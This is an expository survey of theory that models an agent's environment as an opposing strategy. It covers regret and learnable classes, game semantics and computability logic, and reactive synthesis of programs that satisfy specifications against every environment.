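# Treating the environment as a strategy that responds to the agent

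## Agent and environment as two strategies in one game

In artificial intelligence, control theory and economics, an agent is a system that acts repeatedly and receives an observation after each action. The agent's environment is whatever determines those observations. Most introductions describe the environment as a place with fixed laws that the agent explores, but one can also describe it as the other player in a game. The environment is then a strategy, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next observation.

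The environment can be anything that responds to the agent by a rule, such as a slot machine, a rival firm or a weather system, and it needs no goals concerning the agent. Treating it as a player makes it possible to guarantee what the agent will achieve whatever the environment does, or whatever it does within stated limits. Several fields arrived at this idea separately. Logicians used it to explain the meaning of formulas through games. Computer scientists used it to derive programs that meet a specification on every possible sequence of inputs, and researchers in online learning used it to drop statistical assumptions about data. It also underlies the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which studies agents meant to cope with any computable environment, and work on imprecise probability, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. These fields differ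 in what they let the agent assume about the environment and in how they measure the agent's performance.

### The interaction protocol

In each round $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment then returns an observation $o_t$ from another finite set. The history $h_t$ is the sequence $a_1o_1\dots a_to_t$. A policy $\pi$ gives, for every history, a probability distribution over the next action. An environment $\nu$ gives, for every history and current action, a probability distribution over the next observation. A reward function scores each round by its action and observation. This is less restrictive than it looks, because the observation can include the score, as the essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out.

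Together the two rules fix the probability of every history:

$$P^{\pi}_{\nu}(a_1o_1\dots a_To_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_{t-1})\;\nu(o_t\mid h_{t-1}a_t).$$

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) starts from this formula and makes no assumptions about hidden states or limited memory. Both rules may depend on the complete past.

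The product splits into a part that contains only $\pi$ and a part that contains only $\nu$. When an agent compares two candidate environments on the same history, its own action probabilities therefore cancel, and only the second part counts as evidence. *AIXIjs* (2017), a guide to a software demonstration of such agents, explains that $\nu$ does not come from a joint distribution over actions and observations, despite the vertical bar in $\nu(o_t\mid h_{t-1}a_t)$. It takes the agent's actions as inputs and assigns them no probability. The only restriction is that an observation cannot depend on later actions. Under this restriction, *AIXIjs* describes the interaction as a two-player game with chance and imperfect information.

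In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent as a function from histories that end in an observation to distributions over actions, and an environment as a function from histories that end in an action to distributions over observations. Swapping the sets of actions and observations therefore turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Abel and colleagues let the agent move first, but only for convenience. Formally, the two players differ only in when they move. Any other difference comes from the analyst, who assigns a reward to one side and asks how well that side can do.

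### Four opponents

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a convenient test case. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The agent receives 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 if it defects alone and 0 if it cooperates alone. In a single round, defecting gives the agent more whatever the opponent does. Over many rounds, the best strategy depends on the opponent, whose move in each round is the agent's observation. Because the moves are simultaneous, the opponent's rule cannot use the agent's current action $a_t$, although the general definition would allow it.

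Four example opponents differ in how they respond to the agent. The first always defects. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the agent defects, then defects forever. The last is a predictor that reads the agent's policy. In each round, it computes the policy's probability of cooperating given the current history, and cooperates with the same probability.

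Always defect is an oblivious environment, one whose behaviour does not depend on the agent's past actions. An opponent that alternated on a fixed schedule or tossed a coin would also be oblivious. Tit for tat and grim trigger are reactive environments, whose behaviour does depend on the agent's past actions. The bandit literature calls this kind of environment an adaptive adversary. The predictor is a policy-dependent environment, whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy itself. Suppose two agents have both cooperated for ten rounds, but one is bound to defect in the eleventh. In round eleven, tit for tat and grim trigger treat the two agents alike, while the predictor defects against the one that will defect and cooperates with the other. To represent the predictor in the product formula, $\nu$ would need $\pi$ as a further argument.

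This breaks an assumption that the standard model makes with little comment, namely that the agent influences the environment only through its actions. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this assumption dualism. It holds for a program that plays chess or Go, but it often fails for agents in the physical world, which are part of the environment and run on hardware within it.

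The reactive pair, tit for tat and grim trigger, illustrates the formula. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability 0.9 in every round, and its first three moves are cooperate, defect, cooperate. Tit for tat replies with cooperate, cooperate, defect, each with probability 1. The history therefore has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the agent collects 3 + 5 + 0 = 8. The same history has the same probability against grim trigger. The two opponents first differ in round four, when tit for tat cooperates again and grim trigger keeps defecting. An agent that never defects cannot tell them apart, because both always cooperate with it.

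### What a guarantee for every environment covers

A worst-case guarantee states that some policy achieves at least a given result in every environment in a class. Because the policy is fixed before the environment is chosen, the guarantee also covers an environment picked by someone who has read the agent's program. Suppose an adversary studies the program and works out, for every possible history, the observation that will hurt the agent most. The resulting table from histories and actions to observations is an ordinary environment, so the guarantee applies to it if it belongs to the class. The adversary gains nothing by waiting to see how the game develops, because the table already lists a response to every development.

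Reversing the order makes the statement much weaker. For every environment there is some policy that does well in it, but this helps only an agent that knows its environment in advance.

The adversary's reply cannot depend on coin flips the agent has yet to make. In a binary guessing game, the agent scores 1 if its action equals the observation and 0 otherwise, with both chosen at the same time. If the policy is deterministic, an environment that contains a copy of the agent's program can compute each guess and return the other symbol, so the agent always scores 0. If the agent tosses a fair coin each round, its expected score is one half per round against any environment, including one built from its own source code. But if the environment receives the current action before it replies, it can return the other symbol every time, and the agent scores 0 even with the coin. The order of moves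 therefore affects the score an agent can guarantee, even though either order works as notation.

The highest expected reward that a policy can secure against the worst environment in a class $\mathcal{C}$ is the maximin value,

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The maximin value is $T/2$ in the guessing game with simultaneous moves. In the prisoner's dilemma against arbitrary opponents it is $T$, or one point per round, because the worst opponent always defects and cooperating against it earns nothing. The agent secures this value by always defecting, but that policy also earns only about one point per round against tit for tat, where cooperating would earn three. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) reduces this problem by computing a separate maximin value for each of many hypotheses about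 how nature is constrained. Nature may respond to past play in any way the constraints allow. Tightening a constraint never lowers the value, and may raise it, and the agent has to match the value of any constraint that holds.

### Regret and learnable classes

Most learning theory uses a more demanding yardstick than the maximin value. The regret of a policy in a given environment is the reward it forgoes by not having known that environment from the start:

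$$R_T(\pi,\nu)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

Regret is never negative. The benchmark $\pi'$ plays its own game against $\nu$, which responds to the actions of $\pi'$. Work on adversarial bandits calls this policy regret, and distinguishes it from external regret, which holds the environment's past responses fixed. Against tit for tat or grim trigger, the best policy over $T$ rounds cooperates until the last round and then defects, for a total of $3T+2$. Against always defect, the best total is $T$. Three simple policies have the following regrets.

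| Agent's policy | Against always defect | Against tit for tat | Against grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $T$ | 2 | 2 |
| Always defect | 0 | $2T-2$ | $2T-2$ |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The predictor has no column because the formula holds $\nu$ fixed while $\pi'$ varies. Against an agent that always defects, the predictor plays exactly as always defect does, so the regret is 0, although a cooperator would have earned three points a round.

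A class of environments is learnable if a single family of policies, one for each horizon $T$, has average regret $R_T/T$ that goes to zero in every environment in the class. The policy may depend on the horizon but not on which environment is the true one. The three opponents in the table form a learnable class, and an agent that plays tit for tat learns it. Ordinary bandits, in which each observation depends only on the current action, are also learnable. The agent plays the action with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. With $K$ actions, regret still grows at least like $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case, but each bad choice lowers the reward in only one round.

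In some classes of environments, every agent has high regret in at least one environment. The standard counterexample, which Leike's thesis takes from earlier work by Marcus Hutter, has two environments and two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the first environment, taking $\alpha$ in round one leads to hell, with reward 0 forever, and taking $\beta$ leads to heaven, with reward 1 forever. In the second environment the actions are swapped. An agent that opens with $\alpha$ has regret $T$ in the first environment and 0 in the second, and an agent that opens with $\beta$ has the reverse. Randomizing does not help, because an agent that opens with $\alpha$ with probability $p$ has regrets $pT$ and $(1-p)T$, and one of them is at least $T/2$. After one round the agent knows which environment it is in, but it can no longer change its rewards.

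Hell is a trap, a situation where a finite number of actions causes a loss that can never be recovered. Traps do not by themselves make a class unlearnable. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, give a version with one environment, where the agent can pray or curse in each round and a single curse sends it to hell forever. They remark that any algorithm without prior knowledge must fail in it. An agent that knew the rules would pray, so the failure comes from having to choose before learning which action is fatal.

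Grim trigger is a trap of the same kind. It did no harm in the table because opening with cooperation lost little against all three opponents, but it does harm once the class also contains an inverted twin. The twin cooperates in round one, then cooperates forever if the agent opened with defection and defects forever if the agent opened with cooperation. An agent that opens with cooperation loses about four points per round against the twin, and one that opens with defection loses about two per round against grim trigger. The best hedge is to cooperate in round one with probability one third, which still leaves a regret of about $4T/3$.

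To rule out traps, Ryabko and Hutter define a recoverable environment as one in which the best long-run average reward (strictly, the upper limit of the average) is still attainable after any finite sequence of actions. Tit for tat qualifies, since one round of unrewarded cooperation ends its retaliation. Recovery also has to be fast. Poland and Hutter describe a milder hell that the agent can leave by praying for as many consecutive rounds as have already passed. Escape is always possible, yet their algorithm, which never quite stops exploring, almost surely ends up in hell forever. Ryabko and Hutter therefore add the stronger condition that the reward lost in recovering from $k$ bad actions must grow more slowly than $k$.

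The same obstacle appears in much simpler models. *Influential Bandits* (2025) studies slot machines whose future losses change when the agent pulls an arm. Average regret cannot vanish in general, because in some cases pulling a certain arm has irreversible consequences. In simulations on random instances, the paper's method had roughly linear regret on average, while a standard method had roughly quadratic regret. On some instances the regret of the paper's method grew sublinearly, which suggests that in many cases the agent can make up for its mistakes. How common such cases are outside simulations would have to be measured.

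### When the true environment is not among the hypotheses

A learnability guarantee helps an agent only if the true environment belongs to the class that the guarantee covers. Learning theory calls this assumption realizability. Leike's thesis adopts it and describes it as weak as long as the class is large enough, for example the class of all computable environments. Appel and Kosoy find it unrealistic for agents in the physical world, because an exact description of the world would need an astronomically large set of states and far more computation than the agent has. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* adds that self-reference is a problem, because an agent whose hypotheses contained a full model of itself could adopt the policy of doing the opposite of what the model predicts.

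Suppose an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma and all of its hypotheses describe oblivious opponents. Defection is the better move in every round under each hypothesis, so always defecting has zero regret throughout the class. Against tit for tat, however, this agent's regret is $2T-2$. It may never correct its mistake, however much data it sees, because one of its hypotheses predicts steady defection from the opponent.

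Such a failure can occur without a reactive opponent. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* constructs an agent with two actions, one of which is always worse, and hypotheses that are all bandits. The agent plays the worse action as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. Under any bandit hypothesis the pattern soon breaks, and the expected number of bad rounds is below three. In an oblivious environment whose observations always alternate, the agent plays the worse action forever. The example is contrived, as the essay acknowledges. Adding finite-state processes to the hypotheses prevents the failure under alternation, but the agent could instead play the worse action as long as its observations match a sequence that marks the square-free numbers.

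## Game semantics and the machine that must win against any environment

Logicians were among the first to treat the environment as a player. In the late 1950s the philosopher Paul Lorenzen proposed explaining logical formulas through dialogues between a proponent, who defends a formula, and an opponent, who attacks it. If the formula is "A and B", the opponent picks one of the two parts and the proponent has to defend it. The proponent gets to pick when the formula is "A or B". A formula is valid if the proponent has a strategy that wins against every attack, so validity is a worst-case guarantee.

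Lorenzen wanted to justify intuitionistic logic, in which whoever asserts "A or B" must be able to say which one holds. In 1992 Andreas Blass designed games for linear logic, a system in which it matters how many times an argument uses each premise. In *Is game semantics necessary?*, Blass motivates such games with the interaction between a client and a server. "A and B" can mean either that the client gets both or that the client gets only one and must say which. For "A or B", the server chooses which one to provide and tells the client. Negation exchanges the roles of client and server. A server for "A implies B" must deliver B, but may act once as the client of a server for A, at a time it chooses.

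When two games run side by side, the rules must settle who moves next. In Blass's version of the "and" that delivers both, the proponent moves if it is the proponent's turn in either game. In *Games and Full Completeness for Multiplicative Linear Logic* (2013), Samson Abramsky and Radha Jagadeesan, who published their own games for linear logic in 1994, blame this rule for the defects of Blass's semantics. The best-known defect, discussed in *What's in a game?* (2017), is that composition is not associative, so the result of chaining three strategies can depend on which two are joined first.

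### Programs as strategies

*Semantics of Interaction* (Abramsky 2013), lecture notes from a 1995 summer school, avoids the problem by having the opponent move first in every game. When the opponent moves in one of two parallel games, the proponent must reply in that game, because it is the only one where it is the proponent's turn. The notes model a program as a strategy in such a game, and its opponent as the program's context, meaning the user or the rest of the software that calls it.

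A data type is also a game. In the game for truth values, the context requests a value and the program answers true or false. The program has three strategies: answer true, answer false, or never answer. A program that negates a truth value plays two copies of this game, supplying a value in one and requesting a value in the other.

Composing two strategies means letting them play each other and hiding the moves between them. Suppose the negation program gets its input from a strategy that always answers true. The context asks for the output, the negation program asks for its input, the second strategy answers true, and the negation program answers false. Only the context's question and the final answer remain visible. Each strategy is part of the other's environment. Two strategies can also exchange hidden moves forever, so that the context never gets an answer even though each strategy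 always responds to the other.

### Computability logic

These games modelled existing logics and programming languages. Computability logic, which the logician Giorgi Japaridze introduced in 2003, instead starts from games and derives a logic from them. *A Survey of Computability Logic* (Japaridze, 2016) describes it as a theory of computability in the sense that classical logic is a theory of truth. Formulas in computability logic stand for tasks, and a task is solvable if some machine always succeeds at it.

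The two players are the machine, written $\top$, and the environment, written $\bot$. A run is a finite or infinite sequence of moves, each labelled with the player who made it, so a history is a finite run. A game $A$ consists of a set of legal runs and a function that names the winner of each:

$$A=(\mathbf{Lr}^A,\mathbf{Wn}^A),\qquad \mathbf{Wn}^A:\mathbf{Lr}^A\to\{\top,\bot\}.$$

A run is legal exactly when all its finite initial segments are. If a run is illegal, the player who made the first illegal move loses.

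Computing a function is a game with two moves. In the game for computing $n+1$, the environment names a number $n$ and the machine replies with a number. The machine wins if its reply is $n+1$. It also wins if the environment never names a number, since it then had nothing to do. The machine loses if the environment names a number and it never replies. A proposition is a game with no moves, which the machine wins if the proposition is true.

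The machine is a deterministic Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with an extra tape that lists all moves so far. Japaridze's *In the beginning was game semantics* allows the environment to be anything, including "the blind forces of nature, or the devil himself". The environment need not follow an algorithm, and it may make any finite number of moves between two steps of the machine. *Fundamentals of computability logic 2020* (Japaridze, 2019) therefore does not define an environment's strategy. The machine wins a game if it wins every run that could appear on its tape, whatever moves the environment makes and whenever it makes them.

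The environment is often a person who is using the machine and wants it to win. Someone who asks a computer for 28% of a sum on a tax return gains nothing if the computer loses by giving the wrong number.

### Choice and parallel play

Logical operations build new games out of old ones. "And" and "or" each come in two forms.

| Operation | How the players play it | When the machine wins |
|---|---|---|
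| $\neg A$ | They play $A$ with roles exchanged | The run, with its labels exchanged, is a loss for the machine in $A$ |
| $A\sqcap B$ (choice "and") | The environment picks one game | It wins the chosen game, or the environment never picks |
| $A\sqcup B$ (choice "or") | The machine picks one game | It picks a game and wins it |
| $A\wedge B$ (parallel "and") | They play both games | It wins both |
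| $A\vee B$ (parallel "or") | They play both games | It wins at least one |

*Ptarithmetic* (Japaridze, 2009) illustrates the two kinds of "or" with prime numbers. In both games the environment first names a number $n$. In the choice version, $\mathit{Prime}(n)\sqcup\neg\mathit{Prime}(n)$, the machine has to pick the true side, which means testing whether $n$ is prime. In the parallel version, $\mathit{Prime}(n)\vee\neg\mathit{Prime}(n)$, the machine doesn't have to do anything, because one side is true and it needs to win only one.

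The difference is more striking when the component games have moves. Let $\mathit{Chess}$ be chess from White's side, with draws ruled out, so that $\neg\mathit{Chess}$ is chess from Black's side. In $\mathit{Chess}\vee\neg\mathit{Chess}$ the machine plays White on one board and Black on the other, and needs to win on only one of them. It can do this without knowing any chess strategy, by copying moves between the boards. It waits for the environment's opening move on the board where the environment has White, and makes the same move on the other board. When the environment replies there, the machine copies the reply back to the first board, and so on. Both boards then show the same game, and since the machine plays White on one and Black on the other, it wins on one of them. In Abramsky's version of the example, the two opponents are the grandmasters Garry Kasparov and Nigel Short, who are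 in effect playing each other.

In $\mathit{Chess}\sqcup\neg\mathit{Chess}$, the machine must choose a colour and then win a single game, so it cannot win by copying moves. Some machine can still win, because chess is finite and, without draws, one colour has a winning strategy that a large enough table could store. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to compute this table, but winnability in this sense requires only that a suitable machine exist, however impractical.

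Copying also fails if one side has an extra board. In *Computability logic*, Japaridze (2004) considers $\neg\mathit{Chess}\vee(\mathit{Chess}\wedge\mathit{Chess})$, where the machine must win either the first board or both of the others. It can pair the first board with only one of the others, so it loses the whole game if it loses the first board and the unpaired one. In classical logic $A$ trivially implies $A\wedge A$, but here the machine has to win each copy of $A$ separately.

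### The halting game

In the halting game the environment names a program $x$ and an input $y$, and the machine has to say whether $x$ would eventually stop if run on $y$. With $\sqcap x$ for the environment's choice of a value, the game is

$$\sqcap x\,\sqcap y\,\big(\mathit{Halts}(x,y)\sqcup\neg\mathit{Halts}(x,y)\big).$$

No machine wins the game in which the environment names a program and an input and the machine must say whether the program halts on that input. The proof adapts Alan Turing's 1936 argument to games. Suppose a machine $M$ wins. Then we can write a program $D$ that takes the code of a program $x$ and simulates $M$ in a game where the environment names $x$ as both program and input. If the simulated $M$ answers that $x$ halts, $D$ runs forever. If it answers that $x$ does not halt, $D$ stops. Now let the environment name $D$ as both program and input, with the same timing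 as in the simulation. $M$ behaves as it did in the simulation, so $D$, run on its own code, does the opposite of what $M$ answers. Any answer $M$ gives is therefore wrong, and $M$ also loses if it never answers.

The environment in this argument makes its two moves and never reacts to anything. For any single question, some machine gives the right answer, since one machine always answers yes and another always answers no. But no single machine is right about all questions, so the result depends on whether the machine or the environment is fixed first.

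An unwinnable game can still be useful as a resource. Computability logic defines $A\to B$ as $\neg A\vee B$. The exchange of roles in $\neg A$ makes the environment responsible for solving $A$, and the machine may use its solution to solve $B$. Let $A$ be the halting game and let $B$ be the game in which the machine has to say whether a program accepts an input, meaning that it stops and answers yes. No machine wins $B$ alone, but Japaridze describes one that wins $A\to B$:

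1. The environment asks in $B$ whether program $m$ accepts input $n$.
2. The machine asks in $A$ whether $m$ halts on $n$.
3. If the environment answers no, the machine answers no in $B$.
4. If the environment answers yes, the machine runs $m$ on $n$ until it stops, and reports the result in $B$.

If the environment falsely answers that $m$ halts, the machine may keep running $m$ forever and never answer in $B$. It still wins, because the environment has lost $A$.

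This strategy asks about halting once, but other reductions need to ask many times. To find the smallest program that outputs a given number, a machine can go through programs in order of size, ask whether each one halts, run those that do, and stop at the first that outputs the number. Japaridze writes this as a reduction to an unlimited supply of halting games played in parallel.

### Static games

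Computability logic has no rule about whose turn it is. For example, someone might play White against two people on two internet chess boards. After opening on the first board, this player may either open on the second or wait for a reply, and the first opponent may reply in the meantime. If both players can move, the faster one moves first.

In some games, the outcome then depends only on speed. For example, if whoever moves first wins, an environment that is free to act at any speed can always win. To exclude such cases, Japaridze considers only static games, in which a player never loses by being slower. Delaying a player in a run means shifting some of that player's moves later, past moves of the opponent, while keeping each player's own moves in the same order. A game is static if a player who wins a run would still win it after being delayed in any such way. Games in which at most one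 player can move at any time are static, and the operations in the table turn static games into static games.

The copying strategy depends on $A$ being static. Suppose the environment plays $\alpha$ in $A$ and $\beta$ in $\neg A$ before the machine has copied either move. After copying, the record in $A$ is $\bot\alpha,\top\beta$, and the record in $\neg A$, with its labels exchanged, is $\top\beta,\bot\alpha$. The record in $A$ is this relabeled record with the machine's move delayed. If the relabeled record is a win for the machine in $A$, the record in $A$ is also a win, because $A$ is static. If the relabeled record is a loss in $A$, the machine has won $\neg A$. In the race, the environment can move first on both boards and win both, so "A or not A" would fail even for parallel play.

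The environment's speed does not affect which static games a machine can win. Japaridze compares the machine above with one that decides when the environment may move, and proves that the same static games are winnable in both models. Even if network delays cause messages to cross and the players in a static game record the moves in different orders, each can safely rely on its own record.

### Whether a strategy is a function of the history

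Lorenzen and Blass defined a strategy as a function from histories to moves, and Section 1 defined a policy similarly. *From formulas to cirquents in computability logic* (Japaridze, 2009) gives two arguments against this definition. The first is that when both players have legal moves, two such functions do not determine who moves next.

In one of Japaridze's examples, the machine should wait for the environment to move if a certain statement about all numbers is true, and search for a counterexample if it is false. No algorithm can tell in general which is the case. The machine succeeds by searching while it watches for the environment's move, so it never has to decide whose turn it is.

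Japaridze's second argument is about efficiency. A personal computer plays one very long game against its user. If its strategy were a function of the whole history, it would have to reread that history before every response and would become slower with use. Abramsky and Jagadeesan define strategies as functions of the latest move alone, but a computer's response depends on more than the last keystroke.

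The first argument shows that a list of moves without times is too little information, but it does not rule out functions altogether. The machine is deterministic, so its behaviour at each step, including doing nothing, depends only on what has appeared on its tape and at which step. If waiting counts as an action and silence as an observation, its behaviour is again a function of the history.

The efficiency argument is an even weaker objection to functions. A program that displays the total of all numbers typed so far computes a function of the entire history, yet it stores one number and performs one addition per entry. Describing a strategy as a function doesn't specify how a machine computes it. This is a shortcoming for a theory of the time and memory that computation requires, but the function is enough to determine what a strategy achieves against every environment. Japaridze concedes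 that the functional approach may be technically possible. The approach also makes composition easy to define, and Abramsky accordingly calls strategies "(partial) functions extended in time".

### From proofs to winning machines

A formula of computability logic is valid if a machine can win it whatever games its letters stand for. Many valid formulas are also theorems of linear logic, but some are not. One example, which goes back to Blass, is

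$$(P\wedge Q)\vee(R\wedge S)\;\to\;(P\vee R)\wedge(Q\vee S).$$

Each letter occurs once on each side of the arrow, with opposite roles, so the machine can pair the eight boards and copy moves within each pair. It then wins at least one board of every pair. If it loses the left side, it has lost the boards there for both $P$ and $Q$, or for both $R$ and $S$. In the first case it wins $P$ and $Q$ on the right, and in the second it wins $R$ and $S$. Either result is enough to win the right side.

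Linear logic does not prove this formula, even with an added rule that allows premises to go unused. Japaridze concludes that linear logic lacks some valid principles. He attributes this to Jean-Yves Girard, its inventor, fixing the rules before anyone had an exact definition of a resource. Abramsky and Jagadeesan instead changed the games to match the logic more closely. The two sides disagree about whether the proof system or the games should be the standard, and no theorem about either can settle that.

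*In the beginning was game semantics* shows that every proof in linear logic with the added rule can be converted into a machine that wins the game its conclusion stands for. *Ptarithmetic* gives a similar result for efficient machines, with a theory of arithmetic in which every theorem is a task that some machine solves in polynomial time and every number-theoretic task of this kind is expressed by some theorem.

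*The fertile steppe* (Spadoni, 2025), a thesis from an Italian university, proposes a proof that one fragment, called CL15, is decidable. This had been an open question. Decidability would mean that an algorithm could determine whether any given formula of the fragment is valid.

### What a win guarantees

A machine that wins a game succeeds with certainty. The guarantee involves no probabilities and no prior over environments, and realizability is not an issue because the machine has no hypotheses about the environment. The designer can build assumptions about the environment into the rules by making certain moves illegal, or by putting a task for the environment to the left of an arrow, so that an environment that breaks an assumption loses. Reactive synthesis does the same with specifications in temporal logic.

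The result of a game is only ever a win or a loss. A machine that answers the halting question correctly for all programs but one loses the halting game, just like a machine that never answers. The designer can recover some gradation by setting a threshold, for example by counting a machine as the winner of the repeated prisoner's dilemma if its average reward per round reaches a chosen value. The highest winnable threshold is then the maximin value of one point per round. Whether the machine wins does not depend on how much more it could have earned against a more cooperative opponent, such as tit for tat.

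This definition does not include learning unless the designer writes it into the rules. For example, the environment could produce an endless sequence of zeros and ones while the machine predicts each symbol in advance, and the machine wins if it makes only finitely many mistakes. These rules allow the machine any finite period of learning, but no machine wins the game, because the environment can always produce the symbol the machine did not predict, as in the guessing game of Section 1.

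## Reactive synthesis and programs that satisfy a specification against every environment

No algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary game of computability logic, whether some machine wins it. Reactive synthesis restricts the games so that an algorithm can decide this and also construct the winning program. The field began in 1957, when the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method for turning a logical condition on a circuit's behaviour into a circuit that satisfies it. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* traces the field's history from Church's question to tools that design hardware and robot controllers.

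### Church's problem

A reactive program, such as a circuit, turns an infinite stream of inputs into an infinite stream of outputs. In each round the program sets its output variables to true or false, and then the environment sets the input variables. The outputs are the agent's actions, and the inputs are its observations. A specification is a set of infinite sequences of outputs and inputs. A program is a deterministic policy that maps every finite sequence of past inputs to the next output. It satisfies the specification if every infinite sequence of inputs, combined with the program's outputs, belongs to the set. Church's problem is to construct such a program or show that none exists.

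This definition covers reactive environments even though it mentions only input sequences. Against a given program, a reactive environment produces one particular input sequence, which the definition already requires the program to handle. So if a program fails against a reactive environment, it also fails against an oblivious one that supplies the same inputs.

Reactive and oblivious environments differ when one environment has to defeat every program. Suppose the program must win every round of the guessing game from Section 1 and has to move first. A reactive environment can defeat every program, but an oblivious one cannot, because some program has that environment's input sequence built in. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) note in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* that two early attempts at automatic synthesis failed to treat the environment as an adversary and tested only whether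 some sequence satisfies the specification. The guessing game would have passed that test.

### A game on a finite graph

In 1969 Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem for specifications in monadic second-order logic, which can refer to points in time and to sets of them. Their method has four steps:

1. Translate the specification into a finite automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads a sequence round by round and accepts exactly the sequences in the specification.
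2. Make the automaton deterministic, so that each sequence takes it along a single path. Robert McNaughton had shown how to do this in 1966.
3. Use the automaton's states as positions in a game. The program picks outputs, the environment picks inputs, and their choices determine the next position. The program wins if the automaton accepts the infinite play.
4. Compute the positions from which the program can win, and a strategy for winning from them.

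Whether the automaton accepts depends on which positions the play visits infinitely often. The Büchi-Landweber theorem states that one of the players always has a winning strategy, that an algorithm can find it, and that it needs only finite memory. The memory can be large, and Finkbeiner gives an upper bound that grows with the factorial of the number of positions. Under some winning conditions, however, the winner needs to know only the current position. Church never limited the problem to finite-state systems, as *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) points out, but most research did so after the Büchi-Landweber theorem.

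Finkbeiner's main example is an arbiter, a circuit that gives two clients access to a shared resource such as a communication bus. The arbiter must never grant access to both clients in the same round, and it must answer every request with a grant in the same round or later. The automaton only needs to track which requests are unanswered, so the game has four positions. The program wins if each client is free of unanswered requests infinitely often.

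Granting client 1 leads to a position where client 1 has no unanswered request, whatever the environment does, and the same holds for client 2. The program can therefore reach either goal in one round from any of the four positions, so it wins from all of them. The following is one winning strategy.

| Unanswered requests | Program's move | Unanswered after the environment's move |
|---|---|---|
| None | Grant client 1 | None, or client 2 |
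| Client 1 | Grant client 1 | None, or client 2 |
| Client 2 | Grant client 2 | None, or client 1 |
| Both | Grant client 1 | Client 2 |

If play starts without requests, it never reaches the last row, and no client waits more than one round. An even simpler program ignores the requests and grants access to the clients in turn, using one bit of memory. It wins because the specification allows grants that nobody requested.

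Computer scientists call a specification realizable if some program satisfies it against every environment. The arbiter's specification is no longer realizable if every request needs a grant in the same round, because every program then fails against an environment that always makes both requests. By the theorem, such an environment exists for every unrealizable specification of this kind, but the halting game of Section 2 has none.

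### The cost of synthesis

The running time of Büchi and Landweber's method can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the specification. The computer scientist Larry Stockmeyer wrote in 1974 that attempts to find an efficient algorithm were "foredoomed". Costs fell when researchers switched to linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli had introduced for specifying programs. It has operators such as $\mathsf{G}$ (always), $\mathsf{F}$ (eventually) and $\mathsf{X}$ (in the next round). With $r_i$ for a request by client $i$ and $g_i$ for a grant, the arbiter's specification is

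$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg(g_1\wedge g_2)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}(r_1\to\mathsf{F}g_1)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}(r_2\to\mathsf{F}g_2).$$

Translating a formula into an automaton can increase its size exponentially, and making the automaton deterministic can increase it exponentially again. Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from LTL is complete for doubly exponential time, so every algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

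A cheaper fragment called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, covers many practical specifications. Its core is a formula of the form

$$(\mathsf{GF}p_1\wedge\dots\wedge\mathsf{GF}p_m)\to(\mathsf{GF}q_1\wedge\dots\wedge\mathsf{GF}q_n).$$

If the environment makes each $p_i$ true infinitely often, the program must make each $q_j$ true infinitely often. The designer can add initial conditions and rules for single steps. The winning strategy pursues the goals $q_1,\dots,q_n$ in turn. It either moves closer to the current goal or waits in positions where some $p_i$ is false. If it has to wait forever, the environment has broken the assumption and the program wins.

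Bloem and colleagues solve the game in a number of steps proportional to $mnN^2$, where $N$ is the number of states and each step processes a whole set of them. Since $N$ can be exponential in the number of variables, the running time is singly exponential. According to *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024), the standard method cannot be applied if even one property falls outside the fragment, such as the requirement that a robot eventually stays in a stable zone forever. The paper's method accepts a few such properties and remains fast on the rest. Even the arbiter's rule that a grant must follow each request needs an extra variable in GR(1) to record whether a request is unanswered. Still, engineers have used the fragment to synthesize an arbiter for the AMBA bus, an industrial standard, first for three connected devices and later for all sixteen that the standard allows.

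Tools for full LTL have also improved. *SemML 2.0* (2026) attributes the renewed interest in them to translations that produce smaller deterministic automata. Tools that use these translations have won the LTL tracks of the annual synthesis competition since 2018.

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) outperformed dedicated synthesis tools by combining general-purpose AI reasoning models with a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a design. For each of 1,586 specifications from the 2025 competition, the AI model had to write either a circuit that satisfies the specification or an environment that defeats every circuit. If the checker found an error, it returned a counterexample for the next attempt. With two rounds of corrections, GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 specifications, compared with 1,297 for the best dedicated tool. The checker proves each accepted solution correct, so correctness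 does not depend on the AI model's reasoning.

The same paper also includes the problem of producing designs that work for any number of clients, which no algorithm can solve in general. No algorithm can verify all such designs either, so the checker tested each one only up to the largest size in the competition, and the proof does not extend to larger sizes.

### Assumptions as sets of strategies

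Few useful specifications are realizable against every environment. No program can guarantee that a robot will cross a room if the environment may block the door forever, so the designer has to assume something about the environment. The traditional approach is to synthesize a program that satisfies the implication "if the assumption holds, then the goal holds".

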